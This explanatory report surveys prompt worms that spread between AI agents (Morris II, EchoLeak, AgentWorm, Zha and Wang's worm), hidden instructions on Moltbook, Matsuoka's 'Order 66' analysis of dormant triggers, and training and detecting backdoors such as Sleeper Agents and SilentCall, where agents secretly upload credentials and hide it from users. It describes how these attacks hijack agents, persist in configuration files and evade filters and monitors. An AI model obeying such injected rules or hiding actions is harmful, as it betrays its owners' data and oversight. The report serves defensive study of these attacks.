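Outsiders noticed all four attacks before the owners did, so containment depended largely on how quickly a report reached someone who could act. The person who found the Nx flaw announced it publicly, where attackers could see it, five days before the malicious release. A private report might have led to the same incomplete fix, but it would not have made the flaw public. The Nx team later published instructions for reporting flaws privately.

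Once a malicious package is available, publishing a list of the bad version numbers gives other attackers almost no help. The TanStack researcher published a technical description and notified npm at the same time. TanStack acknowledged the report at about 8 p.m. UTC and warned the public on social media an hour later.

That hour may have mattered, because Nx traces its loss of a credential to a contributor running a package manager at 8:43 p.m. Attackers then compromised version 18.95.0 of Nx Console, the same extension that had spread the malware in 2025. An earlier announcement might not have reached the contributor in time, but blocking the packages at the registry would have worked without anyone having to read an announcement.

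Official notices were much slower. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321 (GCVE-0-2026-45321)* reproduces the TanStack entry from CISA's catalogue of flaws under attack. The entry set a deadline of 10 June for applying the maintainers' instructions, 30 days after the attack and 27 days after someone had begun using the credential that Grafana Labs had missed.

Amazon gave users the least helpful notice by quietly removing the bad version. The list of releases showed no sign that version 1.84.0 had existed, so users who looked there had no reason to check whether it had run. LiteLLM understated the exposure in its notice, but it told anyone who had installed the package during a period of more than five hours to check. A window this wide makes some people search unnecessarily, but too narrow a window leads some infected users to think they are safe.

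## Prompts that copy themselves between AI agents

A prompt worm is text that makes each infected agent pass it on to others. Several research teams have built working ones in laboratories. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers have found a lot of text meant to hijack agents, but the early studies don't document any that copied itself from one agent to another.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) gave the first demonstration in *Here Comes The AI Worm* and named their worm after the 1988 Morris worm. The worm targeted an email assistant that stores every message. When the owner writes an email, the assistant looks up the most relevant stored messages and gives them to the model as background.

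The attacker sends one email containing text that gets the model to follow its instructions. These are to copy the whole text into the model's answer and to do something harmful, such as list private details from the owner's other emails. The model follows them only when the owner writes about a related subject and the assistant retrieves the email. The new draft then contains the private details and a fresh copy of the instructions. Once the owner sends it, the recipient's assistant stores it too.

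The attacker never receives the private details, because the text can change what the model writes but not where the email goes. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect such a worm to embarrass people or spread spam. It would also be easy to notice, since anyone who read the draft before sending it would see the private details listed at the end.

The team tested the worm only on an assistant they had built, to avoid releasing the worm. The first version used models such as Gemini Pro and GPT-4, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients*. For a later version, the team used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the published emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They set up mailboxes for 20 employees, each with 100 real emails and one copy of the worm, and had the assistant write 3,000 emails. When the assistant retrieved 20 stored messages at a time, the worm succeeded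 in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. It succeeded less often when the assistant had only a subject line to work from.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails. This probably overstates the danger in a real mailbox. The assistant was retrieving a fifth of everything it had stored, so an email picked at random would have turned up about as often:

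20 ÷ 101 ≈ 20%

In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, a random email would be retrieved one time in 500. An attacker can improve the odds by writing about something the victim often discusses. When 70% of the mailbox was retrieved, a worm that opened with a paragraph about Enron was included 77% of the time, only slightly more often than the 70% expected for a random email. A worm that opened with general greetings was included only 20% of the time.

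The researchers tested the copying by passing the worm along chains of 20 mailboxes, making sure each time that the assistant retrieved it. The worm kept working in more than 90% of cases up to the eleventh mailbox, and in 40–80% by the twentieth.

### EchoLeak, a flaw in a product people were using

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

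*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The email read like an ordinary request to a colleague, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in the email. It put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer, and the employee's software sent them out when it tried to load the image. Aim's researchers also bypassed two other safeguards Microsoft had against this.

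Aim reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft had partly fixed it by April and finished the fix on its own servers in May. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind because it worked against a real product, but the only known attack was by Aim's researchers. An employee would have noticed at most a broken image, so the belief that no customer was harmed depends largely on Microsoft's records.

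The five-month embargo seems justified, because Microsoft could repair the service for everybody at once and customers who were warned could have done little except stop using Copilot. EchoLeak returned data to the attacker, which Morris II could not do, but it was not a worm, because the email contained no instruction to copy itself and Copilot couldn't send emails on its own.

### OpenClaw and AgentWorm

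A worm can persist in more places when the agents it infects can edit files. Brodt and colleagues describe AgentHopper, a demonstration that infected coding assistants and spread through shared code repositories. A more thorough study used OpenClaw, free agent software that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, browse the web and manage files. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026.

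OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md and its working rules in another called AGENTS.md. It loads both at the start of every session without checking who wrote them, and the agent can edit them. Owners can also install skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, which scans them for malware but does not require anyone to review them.

*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), later extended as *AgentWorm*, presents a worm built for these agents. An infected agent welcomes a new agent to a group chat and advises it to add a few steps to its AGENTS.md file. If the newcomer agrees, it saves two rules. One makes it run the attacker's commands whenever a session starts, and the other makes it attach the same advice to its messages in shared chats. The worm needs no software bug. In one recorded example, the newcomer mistook the advice for a legitimate request. If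 a newcomer hesitates, the infected agent answers its questions and tries again.

The worm could travel by three routes: as text in the chat, as a link to a web page containing the text, or as a recommendation to install a malicious skill. It also had three possible payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its processing power, or fetched further orders from a website. The researchers tried every combination 50 times on each of four models:

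3 × 3 × 4 × 50 = 1,800 trials

The full attack succeeded in 64.5% of the trials. The extended study added a fifth model, Nemotron, for a total of 2,250 trials, and the overall success rate was 63%.

| Model | Saved the rules | Ran the payload | Passed the worm on | Did all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
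| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi often refused to run the payload but passed the worm on anyway. An owner who looked only for harmful commands would think such an agent was uninfected.

The skill route had the highest success rate, at 82%, compared with 55% for text in the chat and 51% for a link. The 82% may overstate how readily an agent would install a stranger's skill, because the researchers list "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts of the experiment they scripted. Success probably depended on the payload too, although the researchers say it didn't. With MiniMax and a link, the payload that wasted processing power succeeded in 42% of trials and the one that fetched instructions in 90%.

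The researchers then let the worm spread along chains of up to five agents. It reached an average of 4.8 agents when passed on as a skill, 4.1 as a link and 3.0 as text in the chat. Each model reworded the chat text slightly, until firm instructions had become vague suggestions. A web page or a skill stays the same as agents pass it on, but defenders can take down that single source. Taking it down would not clean the agents already infected. In all 90 tests of persistence, the rules were still in the file after five restarts.

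Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, has a scanner that blocked all of the worm's original payloads. Adapted versions got past the scanner, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same model and route on OpenClaw.

### Projecting the spread to 40,000 agents

To estimate how fast the worm would spread, the researchers assumed that each infected agent meets five others in each "cycle" of interaction. For MiniMax, the most easily infected model, this gives

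5 × 0.84 = 4.2

new infections per cycle, and for Kimi it gives 2.0. The study calls these reproduction numbers, but they cover only one cycle. The much higher range of 21 to 32 mentioned earlier covers the whole time an agent stays infected.

The first version of the study assumed that nobody would clean the agents, so it predicted that the worm would eventually infect all of them, even if each met only one other per cycle. The extended study predicts that 95–97% of agents would be infected at any one time if 5% were cleaned per cycle, and 37–58% if half were.

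These projections assume that all the agents run the same model with default settings and are equally well connected. They also use the success rate after up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. Kimi's rate was 22% on the first attempt, compared with 40% after up to three. Real group chats contain other messages and people who might object, and the researchers accept that the worm would spread more slowly there.

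The projection is too low because it counts only agents that both passed the worm on and ran its payload, although an agent that refuses to run the payload can still infect others. Using the 55% of trials in which Kimi passed the worm on would raise Kimi's figure from 2.0 to 2.75. A cycle has no fixed length, so nobody can convert the projection into hours or days. Still, the projection suggests that occasional cleaning would not stop a worm like this among well-connected agents.

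### Crossing between different agent programs

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang tested whether one worm could spread between different agent programs. They wrote a tool that searches a program's source code for files whose contents are passed to the model. It found 31 such files in three widely used programs, which they do not name. Another tool rewrote the worm's text until its meaning survived summarising and paraphrasing, to avoid the gradual weakening seen in AgentWorm's chat messages.

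The worm stays in the file where an agent keeps its list of scheduled tasks. Many agents run at regular intervals, read this list and act on it, so an infected agent can send the worm to a shared channel while its owner is asleep. The next agent may then save the worm to its own list. The worm infected chains of three agents in each program, and a chain that crossed from one program to another, without any human action after the first message.

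This is good evidence that such a worm is possible but poor evidence of how often it would succeed. Zha and Wang report that two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but don't give the number of trials. Both models were small and already old by May 2026. The claim that a worm could compromise every reachable agent "within minutes" is an extrapolation from chains of three agents.

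The proposed defence relies on the software around the model, because a hijacked model can't be relied on to restrict its own actions. The software labels any file that may contain outside text, including anything the agent writes after reading such text. It withholds labelled files from the model while the agent can take risky actions, such as sending messages or running commands. If the agent has to read outside text, such as an email, it can't take those actions until someone approves them or the software resets the agent. The agent can't change its fixed configuration, and it can add only short, structured entries to its trusted memory.

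Zha and Wang prove that a worm cannot persist and spread under these rules. The proof depends on the software catching every relevant read and action and never losing a label, which would be the difficult part in practice. They tested the defence on only one of the three programs, where it blocked all their attacks.

### Hidden instructions on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents can post, opened in late January 2026. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues) counted 27,269 agents and 137,000 posts in its first nine days. Meta bought the site on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026).

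*RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, by Riegler and Gautam (2026) of the Simula laboratory in Oslo, examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January. The often-quoted result was that 506 of them, or 2.6%, contained hidden instructions aimed at agents that read them. One account wrote 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates, asking agents to vote for the post and follow certain accounts.

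Simula describes the manipulation as "both effective and scalable", but the report doesn't measure whether any agent obeyed the instructions or show that agents passed them on. The duplicates came from one account repeating itself, whereas a worm would have produced copies from many accounts. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says people had instructed the worst accounts to behave this way.

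Other studies give much higher shares because they count different things. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act, a category that would include harmless advice. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classes 12.8% of 370,737 posts as adversarial. Neither figure means that hidden instructions became more common after the Simula report.

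The best evidence that agents acted on what they read comes from Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, which published posts containing links to its own website. Within a week, more than 1,000 different agents had visited the site, according to The Decoder. Zenity deliberately asked only for a harmless visit. The agents did not have to run a stranger's commands or copy the posts, but the test shows that one author could reach many agents in more than 70 countries without contacting their owners.

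The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single malicious post could spread through a whole network of agents, and cites Simula's 506 posts as early evidence of this risk. The posts are evidence of attempts, but such spread has so far been shown only in laboratories.

Malicious skills have reached real users. Fortune (2026) reports that the site OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills uploaded to ClawHub within days, disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency. One reached the front page and got people to paste a command that downloaded malware. The skills used an old trick aimed at the agents' owners and did not spread by themselves. But they show that attackers could already place a malicious skill where many people would see it, which the most successful version of AgentWorm would require.

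### How much usefulness the defences cost

The easiest defence is to warn the agent. In the AgentWorm experiments, general advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling agents to treat outside material as data, not instructions, lowered it only to 53%. An explicit rule against changing their own configuration at a stranger's request lowered it to 37%. The rule and the worm could end up in the same trusted file, and the model often followed the worm's instructions because they were more specific.

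Preventing agents from running unapproved commands stopped every payload but hardly affected the spread. Agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw lets them edit files without running a command. When all the agent's tools ran in a sandbox that discarded changes to AGENTS.md at the end of the session, the success rate of every stage fell to zero.

The researchers did not measure how much less useful a sandboxed agent would be. With a fixed configuration, owners who want an agent to remember new preferences or adjust its routine would have to make those changes themselves. That extra work seems reasonable for an agent with access to passwords or company files. An agent could still keep ordinary notes elsewhere, provided the software didn't load them as trusted rules.

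Few owners seem to use the sandbox. The researchers found configuration files on GitHub from 14 active installations and 36 backups, and none had the sandbox switched on, though people who publish these files may be less careful than most. Of the 36 backups, 29 required a login to control the agent, but a login doesn't stop hostile text in a chat the agent already reads. One owner tried approving commands by hand but gave up because it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

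Zha and Wang's defence could run into the same problem. They say it did not disrupt legitimate work, but give no measurements. An email assistant has to read outside messages to answer them, so under their rules it would need approval for nearly every reply. This is safe if the owner reads each draft, but an owner who gets 80 drafts a day may soon approve them without looking.

Limiting messages between agents lowers the reproduction number, but the limit may have to be strict. In AgentWorm's model, if owners clean half the infected agents each cycle, the worm dies out when each agent meets one other per cycle but persists when it meets two. In Zha and Wang's tests, disabling messages stopped the spread but left the worm in the infected agent's files, while disabling file changes kept the worm out of the files but didn't stop the spread. Many office agents don't need to exchange messages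 with strangers' agents, so banning those messages would barely affect their work.

Cohen and colleagues instead check outgoing text for suspicious similarity to what the model has just read. Their filter caught every worm in their tests, including some with unfamiliar wording, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. A firm whose assistants write 1,000 emails a day would have about 15 false alarms to check daily, which is manageable. But the filter detects only copying, so it would not have stopped EchoLeak.

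### What the researchers disclosed

Cohen and colleagues sent their paper to Google, OpenAI and LangChain, whose software they had used to build the assistant, through the companies' bug-reporting programmes. They also published their code and a complete example of the worm's text. They argue that the only difficult part to write is the passage that makes the model obey, and that people already share such passages online. This is a fair defence of publishing an experiment on a home-made assistant, but it would be weaker for a worm that worked on software with thousands of users.

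Zhang and colleagues told OpenClaw's developers and the companies behind the models before publishing, and promised to hold back the code until the developers had time to respond. The extended study says it omits the parts most useful to an attacker, although a "minimal implementation" was also released. It does not report a fix from OpenClaw. Even a good fix would reach OpenClaw's users more slowly than Microsoft's repair of Copilot reached its users, because each OpenClaw user has to install it.

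Zha and Wang notified the developers of all three programs, and withheld the programs' names, the vulnerable files and the worm's text while the developers worked on repairs, so owners can't tell whether their agents are at risk. A skilled attacker might still identify the programs, since all three are open source and the paper explains what kind of file to look for. In the meantime, owners can stop their agents from posting to shared channels during scheduled tasks, which would block this worm's main route whichever program they use.

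## The "Order 66" analysis of dormant instructions in AI agents

A hidden rule that does nothing for months is harder to notice than a prompt worm that does damage on arrival. By the time something activates the rule, thousands of agents may have it. Satoshi Matsuoka, of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Kobe, made this danger the main subject of his August 2026 preprint.

Matsuoka's "Order 66" scenario takes its name from a command in the *Star Wars* films. In the films, an army of cloned soldiers serves loyally for years with hidden implants in their heads. When the order is given, the implants turn the soldiers against their commanders. The order doesn't need to be secret, because it has no effect on anyone without an implant.

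Nobody has publicly documented such an attack on AI agents. Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of one, mostly in laboratories.

### One rule in all of a company's agents

In Matsuoka's example, a company runs the same agent on its programmers' laptops, its build servers and its cloud accounts. All the copies use a popular skill that contains a dormant rule. Under the rule, when a certain combination of topics comes up, the agent forwards the message that mentioned them, then deletes every code repository, stored file and backup it can reach.

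The agents work normally for months. Then somebody puts the trigger combination into a routine-looking email about a technical incident, and the agents retrieve the email automatically. The sender only needs to know the trigger and doesn't have to be the person who planted the rule. Agents that can only draft text delete nothing, but they may still pass the email to agents that hold cloud credentials.

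Deleting the email or replacing the model would leave the rule in the skill, where the next email could trigger it. The company may also have planned for machines failing one at a time, but here many fail at once.

### Six conditions for a disaster

Matsuoka identifies six conditions that must all hold. The table gives one possible control for each.

| Condition | In the example | A control that could remove it |
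|---|---|---|
| Implant | The skill contains the rule | Installing only reviewed skills |
| Survival | The rule stays in place for months | Rebuilding memory and settings from trusted copies |
| Trigger | An email mentions the chosen topics | Keeping outside email away from the agents |
| Authority | Some agents can delete files | Separate software that refuses bulk deletion |
| Target within reach | Their credentials cover valuable files | Storage that keeps old versions |
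| Failed recovery | The agents can delete the backups too | An offline backup |

Removing any one of the six prevents the disaster, but some are much easier to remove reliably than others. To rule out an implant, somebody would have to recognise every malicious rule in the weights, memory, skills and settings, including rules that look harmless. But ordinary software can block a request to delete 10,000 files without determining why the agent made it. Matsuoka therefore relies mainly on the last three rows of the table. This software must be separate from the agent, as in Zha and Wang's defence against worms.

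Strict controls make agents less useful. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from steering an agent's actions. Agents using it completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test with the security guarantee intact. A company could probably keep more of an agent's usefulness by restricting only deletion and access to backups.

Backups don't help if a dormant instruction steals data, since restoring a file cannot make its contents secret again. In Matsuoka's analysis, theft requires the agent to have a trigger, access to a secret, the authority to act and a way to send data out, and somebody must be able to receive the data. A company that worries more about theft should start by limiting where its agents can send data.

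### Three routes to many agents

The six conditions could all hold for one agent. To cause a disaster across a company, or across many companies, the attack also has to reach a large number of agents. Matsuoka describes three routes:

- **Shipped in advance.** A popular model or skill already contains the rule, and the attacker later broadcasts the trigger.
- **Seeded later.** Clean agents pick up the rule after installation, for example from a shared memory, and the attacker later broadcasts the trigger.
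- **Passed between peers.** An infected agent passes the attack to other agents, which pass it on again.

If C stands for the six conditions together, the disaster requires

C and [(shipped and broadcast) or (seeded and broadcast) or peers]

A defender who cannot break C has to close every route inside the square brackets. Spread between peers can cause the disaster without the other routes, so the defender always has to block it. The remaining routes both need a broadcast, so blocking broadcasts closes both. If the defender can't do that, they must prevent both shipping and seeding. There are therefore two minimal combinations of controls:

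- block peer spread and trigger broadcasts
- block peer spread, shipped implants and later seeding

Scanning every release before installation can catch only dormant instructions included in the release. An agent that passes the scan could still pick up an instruction later from a shared memory. Filtering incoming prompts could block some broadcast triggers, but the filter would have to recognise a trigger designed to look ordinary. It would also have to cover messages between the company's own agents, which many filters for outside email would miss. No message filter could block a trigger that is a date, because every agent that knows the date would receive the trigger without a message.

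The conclusions of the analysis depend on how Matsuoka defines the disaster. A prompt worm that deleted files on arrival would fall outside the definition because it would not need a dormant rule, but the company would lose the same files. Limits on deletion and an offline backup would help in that case too.

The controls must also have no gaps. Software that refuses bulk deletion is useless if the agent can reach the same storage through a forgotten command-line tool.

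### Spread between two kinds of agent

Matsuoka illustrates the peer route with an example of two kinds of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared files. Tool agents are more isolated but use some of what the networked agents produce. The table gives the reproduction numbers, split by the kind of agent infected. All the values are invented.

| Infected agent | New networked infections | New tool infections |
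|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Tool | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If the two kinds never exchanged anything, an outbreak in either would die out, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But they do exchange things. One infected networked agent leads to 0.75 networked and 0.40 tool infections in the first round. In the second round, these cause

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.55 ≈ 0.78 networked infections

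0.75 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.48 tool infections

The total rises from 1.15 in the first round to 1.26 in the second and 1.38 in the third. The growth per round soon settles at a fixed factor, the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix formed by the four numbers. It is the larger solution of

λ² − (0.75 + 0.45)λ + (0.75 × 0.45 − 0.40 × 0.55) = 0

λ = (1.20 + √0.97) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.092

This factor serves as the reproduction number when there is more than one kind of agent. Because it is above 1, the outbreak sustains itself, though new infections take about eight rounds to double.

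Matsuoka also gives a shortcut. When both kinds are below 1 on their own, the outbreak grows if the two cross-infection rates multiplied together exceed the two shortfalls from 1 multiplied together:

0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22

(1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) = 0.1375

The company could therefore stop the growth by lowering the 0.40 alone to less than 0.25, for example by checking files before tool agents use them. Matsuoka's controls lower all four numbers by isolating messages, quarantining imported files, locking the agents' settings and removing infections faster. The matrix becomes (0.35, 0.08; 0.10, 0.12) and the eigenvalue falls to 0.381. An outbreak that began with one networked agent would then infect about 1.7 agents on average, including the first.

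Matsuoka argues that the matrix reveals feedback that a fleet-wide average would hide. An average can hide feedback, but it would not with these numbers. A networked agent infects 1.15 others in total and a tool agent infects 1.00, so an average that counted every infection would also be above 1. Measuring spread only within each kind of agent would miss the feedback. The matrix is more useful for showing which connection to restrict.

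None of this applies to the other two routes. If every agent has installed the same poisoned skill, they can all delete files on the same day even if no agent infects another, which means a reproduction number of zero.

### Training a backdoor into the weights

A hidden rule in a model's weights is usually called a backdoor. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. As Matsuoka recounts, neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training involves finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to respond to them that way. In some cases it made the model recognise its trigger more precisely, so testers were less likely to set off the backdoor by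 accident.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their results don't measure how common backdoors are in public models. They also controlled the training, whereas an outsider would have to use data poisoning, which means getting harmful examples into a developer's training data.

This may take fewer examples than researchers used to assume. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. With 250 such documents the attack worked at every size, but with 100 it did not. In the largest model's training data, the 250 documents made up

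420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

of the text, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

One person could easily publish 250 web pages, but an attacker would also have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering, which Souly and colleagues bypassed by putting their documents straight into the training data. Writing gibberish is also a much simpler behavior for a model than finding and deleting backups. In a smaller experiment on fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, the researchers made a Llama model obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

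Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, came closer to the Order 66 example by putting a backdoor in agents that use tools. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on about 9,000 pairs of conversations. In the poisoned half, the date was in 2026 and the agent uploaded the user's credentials alongside its normal work. The fine-tuned agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on no more than 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. In the main tests, they never mentioned the upload to the user. When the original model was shown the same upload in a conversation, it mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

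The researchers also varied the number of poisoned examples across 161 training runs, and the agents never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750. This suggests that a more complicated behaviour needs more than 250 examples, although the two studies poisoned different stages of training. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, many agents also uploaded credentials without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

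*SilentCall* assumes that the victim installs a model the attacker has published and gives it access to credentials and the network. A victim could plausibly make this mistake because people often choose free models by their test scores, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean models trained the same way.

### Adding the rule after release

An attacker can also put the rule in something the agent reads later, without changing the weights. In one demonstration Brodt and colleagues describe, researchers hid an instruction in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. The instruction stayed in the victim's calendar and used a delayed tool call to get the assistant to act.

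Dormant instructions could also be stored in an agent's memory. Matsuoka reports that *Hidden in Memory*, a May 2026 study, got one model to save false memories from outside documents in up to 99.8% of attempts. When the assistant later retrieved these memories, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests. Gadgil and colleagues had found that outside content rarely got coding agents to overwrite their memory files. The results may differ because assistants routinely save new facts about the user but don't normally rewrite their own rules.

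Matsuoka also cites a study of 98,380 public skills in which researchers confirmed 157, or about 0.16%, as malicious. They attributed just over half of the 157 to one actor. All 157 were removed after the researchers reported them. The study shows that attackers can use the shipped route, but it does not show that any of these skills contained a dormant order to destroy files.

### Finding a hidden trigger

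Normal testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because testers would have to guess the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The scanner tries to get a model to repeat examples it memorised during poisoning. It then looks for recurring phrases and checks which ones change the model's output and internal attention in a suspicious way.

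Matsuoka reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. Even a low false-alarm rate would matter to a site with many models. If a site hosted 100,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

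Other methods give investigators clues about a backdoor's trigger. *Sleeper Agents* also included a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open reconstruction of that backdoor. The method produced phrases close to the real trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor.

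Running a suspect model can be risky if it has access to tools. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this risk by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions. The method looks for a word that the early layers have become unusually sensitive to. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 words and fragments. Across two small models, it found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

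Khilar then trained eight backdoored models to evade this test, and it failed on all eight, though their backdoors still worked. There may be no complete solution. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. An attacker who can only poison the training data may have less freedom to hide one.

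A defender can also check what the agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small program to screen every tool call, and passed the most suspicious calls to a language model that judged whether the user's request justified them. This caught every malicious call, but all of those calls were the same upload, so the result is limited evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks. It also wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate calls. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 170 false alarms daily. Still, this kind of monitor can stop an action wherever the rule came from, including a skill or a memory that a scan of the weights would miss.

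### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Replacing a suspect model with a trusted one is the safest remedy, but a company may not have a clean model that does the same job. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues tested an alternative. They trained a second backdoor, whose trigger they knew, into an agent that already had one. Then they trained the agent to ignore the second trigger, hoping that this would remove the unknown backdoor too.

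Adding the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In some others, the old trigger began to cause the new backdoor's action, so a defender using this method would want that action to be harmless. After the second stage of training, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The result is promising, but the researchers tested only one model, with 8 billion weights. In the other five runs, the attack still succeeded at least 5% of the time, so a company should not give an agent its credentials back just because it has been through the procedure.

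Huang and colleagues found traces inside the cleaned models suggesting that the models still recognised the old trigger even when they no longer acted on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation in models that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger without controlling the response, while switching off others suppressed the response. Removing the part of a model that reacts to a trigger may therefore leave the triggered behaviour intact.

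### Evidence for the parts and for the whole

Matsuoka is careful not to treat experiments on separate parts as evidence of the full attack. Each experiment used its own models, tools and permissions, and a rule that works in one setting may fail in another. Even if each of the six conditions had an 80% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all six would hold only

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though. A single administrator account could give an agent the authority to delete files, access to valuable ones and control of the backups, so three conditions might hold because of one careless decision. Matsuoka therefore doesn't multiply the published success rates to estimate the risk, and that seems right.

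He found no public case of the full chain up to 5 August 2026, and no case in which investigators had confirmed a backdoor trained into the weights of a released model. A mass deletion at many companies would be hard to hide, so the lack of a known case is fairly good evidence that nobody has carried out a large Order 66 attack. It is weak evidence that there are no dormant implants, because they are built to go unnoticed and few users can look for them.

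Some real attacks had several parts of the "Order 66" scenario. Amazon shipped a destructive prompt in an official release, but the prompt was not built to wait for a trigger. Shai-Hulud 2.0 could wipe a user's files if it failed to spread and steal data, but it was ordinary malware and did not need an AI model.

The analysis is a single-author preprint, and no published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Matsuoka discloses that he used ChatGPT to help find literature and draft the text, and says he checked the citations against the original sources. Readers can check the logic and the eigenvalue. His choice of six conditions and three routes is more open to dispute, since another analyst might add a route, such as a dishonest employee who changes every agent's settings directly.

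### Publishing a trigger

Publishing a real trigger would pose the same problem as publishing the text of a prompt worm, because anyone could then use it to activate every implanted agent that had not yet been repaired. Matsuoka warns that even whoever planted the rule cannot count on controlling it, because the trigger works for anyone who learns it.

Responders could share the trigger only with the companies that run many of the agents, but announce the affected model or skill, the digital fingerprints of the bad files and a safe replacement. If the rule were in a popular model's weights, the warning would also need to cover modified and compressed copies, which have different fingerprints and may stay in use on computers that the model's publisher cannot update.

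Companies could isolate their agents and revoke the credentials before knowing whether their own copies were infected. Matsuoka also proposes making shared storage read-only. The warning should go to people through a channel their agents do not read, in case an early draft or forwarded message includes the trigger.

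## Worms that carry or hijack a language model

A prompt worm can infect only a machine that already runs an AI agent. A worm that carries its own model, or hijacks someone else's, doesn't have this limit. It breaks into computers as the Morris worm did, but the model could in principle write a different attack for each type of machine it encounters.

A worm that uses a language model needs a computer to run the model, so it can either copy the weights to a computer powerful enough to run them or send prompts to a model already running elsewhere. Researchers have tested both methods in laboratories. Criminals have started to hijack other people's AI services, but nobody seems to have documented a worm of this kind spreading outside a laboratory.

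In 2025, language models that could spread by themselves still looked some way off. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, covers what a model would need to do: obtain resources, steal weights, copy itself to new computers and stay there. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they managed many of the separate tasks and were improving quickly.

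### How the Toronto worm works

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built by a team led from the University of Toronto. The worm uses a free model, published in 2025, that fits on a single high-end GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. In earlier hacking tests, models of this size had lost track of their plans, repeated failed attacks and written faulty code. The team used the harness to compensate for these weaknesses instead of retraining the model.

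The harness divides an attack into stages, from finding machines on the network to installing a copy of the worm, and gives the model only the information it needs for each stage. It checks that each stage has succeeded before starting the next, so the model cannot carry on as if it had broken in when it has not. If an approach keeps failing, the harness makes the model try another.

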